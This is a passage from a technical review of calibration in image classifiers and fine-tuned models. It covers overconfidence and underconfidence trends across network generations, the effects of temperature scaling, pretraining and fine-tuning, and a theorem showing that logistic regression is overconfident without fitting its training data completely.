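Guo and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, even though larger networks can make fewer mistakes. Batch normalisation slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both low and high learning rates. Even the smallest ResNets were somewhat miscalibrated, so overconfidence does not begin at some particular size. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

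Guo and colleagues argue that larger networks become more overconfident because they can reach a lower training loss by raising their confidence late in training. By the logit-scale argument, the training loss is lowest when average confidence is close to training accuracy. Suppose a small network can classify only 60 percent of the training images and 55 percent of the test images correctly. Its confidence settles near 0.60, so it is overconfident by about 0.05. A large network that fits all the training images and gets 72 percent of the test images right can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence toward 1, so its overconfidence can grow toward 0.28. One of Guo and colleagues' networks, a wide 32-layer residual network, had an accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-100 and an average confidence of 87 percent, so its overconfidence was 0.15, about half of that limit.

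A network's size affects its overconfidence only in relation to the amount of training data. In an experiment by Carrell and colleagues, the same vision transformer became overconfident when trained on 10,000 fixed images but not when trained on fresh ones.

### Better-calibrated networks in 2021

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) asked whether the trend towards worse calibration had continued. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Most had been trained on a very large dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on ImageNet, the final task. They compared the classifiers on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and kept another 10,000 for temperature scaling.

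Newer networks did not continue the trend toward worse calibration. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and a family of large residual networks called BiT were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers remained better calibrated after temperature scaling, and vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. Within most families, larger networks still had a higher ECE, but the differences were small. A large vision transformer had an error of 11.8 percent and an ECE of 1.7 percent, compared with 19.4 and 1.0 percent for a small one. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident on ordinary test images.

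Minderer and colleagues tested how the amount of pretraining affects calibration by comparing BiT networks of two sizes, each pretrained separately on three datasets. The table gives their ECE on ImageNet after fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | Smaller BiT network | Larger BiT network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

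More pretraining data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. The length of pretraining had a clearer effect. In one comparison, longer pretraining lowered the error from 23.2 to 17.6 percent but raised the ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 percent. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture, particularly the absence of convolutions, accounts for much of the difference between model families.

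However, the table is weak evidence about overconfidence. Its figures were measured after temperature scaling, which removes the kind of error that oversized logits cause, so they include only the error that one temperature cannot correct. All the BiT networks were also fine-tuned on ImageNet in the same way at the end, which could have erased differences from pretraining.

The number of bins also affects comparisons: after temperature scaling, the ECE of the BiT networks rose with their error at some bin counts and fell with it at others. ECE differences of a fraction of a point between accurate networks are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated. Such differences may also matter little in practice. For a user who could pay a fixed cost to send doubtful images to a person, a BiT network with 8 points less error was cheaper than one with 0.9 points less ECE, unless the user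 sent more than 70 percent of the images.

### Underconfident networks in 2025

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence instead. They measured the calibration of six trained networks from a public library, three from an older generation and three from a newer one, on ImageNet with 15 equal-count bins. They used a tenth of the ImageNet validation images to fit corrections such as temperature scaling and tested on the rest.

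| Network | Design | Training before the final stage on ImageNet | Direction on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Overconfident |
| Swin | Transformer | None | Overconfident |
| ViT | Transformer | Full ImageNet collection | Overconfident |
| BEiT | Transformer | Full collection, first by filling in hidden parts of images, then with labels | Underconfident |
| EVA | Transformer | Full collection, by filling in hidden parts of images | Underconfident |
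| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Full collection | Underconfident |

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, roughly ten times as many as the 1,000-class version on which all six networks finished training. The table shows the directions that Hekler and colleagues report for each generation as a group.

The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 9.4 percent, and the vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an ECE of 3.8 percent. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was only about 77 percent. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 percent for ConvNeXt and 2.1 percent for the vision transformer. Most of the error therefore came from the scale of the logits, as it does when logits are too large, but here the correction had to enlarge them.

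Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate the causes, which they say could include architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation. Their results do suggest that neither convolutional architecture nor pretraining data alone determines the direction of the error. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are both convolutional but err in opposite directions, and so do the vision transformer and ConvNeXt, although both were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. The details of the training recipe are a more likely cause. Label smoothing is one candidate, because it gives the loss its minimum at a finite margin. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, the only strongly underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was also the only one trained with label smoothing. But three networks in each group are too few to settle the question.

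Underconfidence on ordinary images can make a network better calibrated on unusual ones. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy fell for all the networks. ECE rose for the older ones, as in earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

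Newer networks may be better calibrated on unfamiliar images because they start out underconfident, not because they judge those images better. Confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy on such images, so an underconfident network becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned that such a network is biased towards a particular amount of distortion. Correcting the underconfidence on ordinary images removes this protection against overconfidence on distorted ones. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of severity and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

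### One pass over many images

According to Berta and colleagues, networks trained with one pass through a very large dataset are often well calibrated without any correction, while networks trained with many passes through a smaller one usually are not.

When a network is trained on an image for the first time, as in Carrell and colleagues' experiment with fresh images, it cannot have memorised the label, so its mistakes limit how large the logits grow.

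The two regimes differ only in degree. Five passes through a billion images give a network much less opportunity to fit individual labels than 350 passes through 45,000, and random shifts and flips make repeated images partly new. Carrell and colleagues therefore predict calibration from the difference between training and test error, not from the number of passes. Evidence from ImageNet is consistent with this. Before temperature scaling, the 152-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues had an ECE of 5.48 percent on ImageNet, and their 110-layer network had 16.53 percent on CIFAR-100, which has about a twenty-fifth as many training images. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in other ways.

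A single pass over the training data does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the entire distribution, and it was still badly calibrated because it could not represent the true probabilities. Guaranteeing calibration requires a flexible network as well as fresh data.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually recreates the conditions in which networks become overconfident, because it repeatedly passes over a small labelled dataset. Berta and colleagues cite several recent studies in which well-calibrated pretrained networks lost their calibration during fine-tuning.

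Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, tracked how calibration worsened from epoch to epoch. CLIP is a network trained on a vast number of captioned web images. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Lv and colleagues adapted it to Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, with MaPLe, a method that learns a few extra input vectors for the image and text halves of the network. They trained on a few labelled images from each of some of the classes, then tested on both those classes and the unseen ones. At every epoch they also measured the average absolute difference between the adapted network's logits and those of the original CLIP.

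At first, accuracy improved quickly, ECE fell and the logits stayed near their original values. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off, but the logits kept changing and ECE began to rise. Late in the run, accuracy was flat on the training classes and falling on the unseen ones, and ECE rose markedly on both. The ResNet-50 runs followed the same order, but this network started out well calibrated.

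A large value on the measure of logit movement does not by itself mean higher confidence, because the measure also counts adding the same number to all the logits, which does not change the probabilities. Lv and colleagues call their evidence illustrative rather than causal, and their reliability diagrams include an underconfident stage as well as a strongly overconfident one.

Tuning can make a network's calibration much worse on classes outside the tuning data. *M-PFT* (2026) compares ways of tuning CLIP on ten datasets with closely related classes. The original network had an average ECE of 4.43 percent on the held-out classes. Tuning with CoOp, which learns only the wording of the text prompt, raised this to 12.63 percent, and a similar method, ProDA, raised it to 9.03 percent. Other tuning methods did far less harm, so the effect on calibration depends on how freely the tuning can move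 the network away from its starting point.

Xie and colleagues found that ECE also reached an early minimum in two other networks, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. After that minimum, ECE rose in both networks while accuracy improved only marginally.

Even if fine-tuning worsens a pretrained network's calibration, the network can still end up better calibrated than one trained from random weights on the same small dataset. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compares the two approaches using 420 networks trained on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated, both on familiar images and on images from a different source, such as another hospital scanner. This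 held for every loss and post-training correction the researchers used.

A network's calibration on ImageNet may not carry over when it is fine-tuned on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer to four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. They first trained only a new last layer and then all the layers, with smaller learning rates in the early ones. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues distorted the images in the skin dataset, ECE rose along with the error for every network, including the two that had become better calibrated on distorted ImageNet pictures. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came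 from training on large amounts of similar data, not from the design of the networks.

### Overconfidence without zero training error

All of these cases are compatible with the idea that a network becomes overconfident because it fits its training images completely. Bai, Mei and colleagues show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a complete fit is not necessary. They study logistic regression with two classes, under conditions that look as favourable as possible:

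- Each example consists of d measurements, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution.
- The label is random, and the probability of the first class is σ(w*·x), where σ is the logistic function and w* a fixed vector. The classifier has exactly this form, so it could represent the true probabilities.
- Training finds the weights ŵ that minimise the cross-entropy on n examples, with no penalty on the weights.
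- Both n and d grow without limit while the ratio d/n approaches a small constant κ, so there are many more examples than weights.

Bai and colleagues prove that, for any p above one half, the true frequency of the class among new examples to which the classifier gives probability p is lower than p. For small κ the gap is approximately C·d/n, where C is positive and depends on p and on the length of w*. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the gap, but the classifier remains overconfident.

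The proof rests on an exact formula for the gap. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w*, and Z is a standard Gaussian variable, then

gap = p − E[σ(r·σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖·sin θ·Z)], with r = ‖w*‖·cos θ / ‖ŵ‖.

One simulated setting has w* of length 1, d = 100 and n = 2,000. The fitted vector partly fits the randomness in the 2,000 labels, which adds an error perpendicular to w* with a squared length of about 0.24. It is therefore about 25 degrees off and a sixth too long, which makes r about 0.78. A stated probability of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. Multiplying by r gives 1.72, or a probability of 0.85, and averaging over Z lowers this to about 0.84, so the classifier is overconfident by about 6 points at this level. With 20,000 examples, the gap would be less than 1 point.

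In the two-class model of Berta and colleagues, too, a classifier whose weight vector points in a slightly wrong direction is calibrated only if that vector is shorter than the ideal one, but the fitted vector here is longer.

The simulations, with 100 measurements and d/n between 0.01 and 0.25, matched the theory closely. Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression directly on the pixels of five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and the classifier was again overconfident on test images. They then replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the fitted classifier's probabilities, to make sure that the model was correct, and the overconfidence became stronger when they trained again.

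The theorem's result depends heavily on some of its conditions. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical statistics gives errors that are about equally likely to be positive or negative. The logistic function also matters because it flattens out for large scores. Bai and colleagues constructed another function, with a suitable loss, for which the classifier is underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. The theorem also excludes weight decay, which would generally shrink the gap.

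The result shows that a classifier can be overconfident without reaching zero training error. With random labels and far more examples (n) than weights (d), the classifier misclassifies some training examples, the loss has its minimum at finite weights, and training doesn't push the logits towards infinity. The classifier is still overconfident because it has fitted some of the noise in the labels. The result doesn't establish that this mechanism explains the overconfidence of deep image classifiers. The gap between confidence and accuracy in the theorem shrinks in proportion to d/n and doesn't come from logits growing without limit, whereas a network that fits every training image can keep raising its confidence until its ECE approaches its test error.
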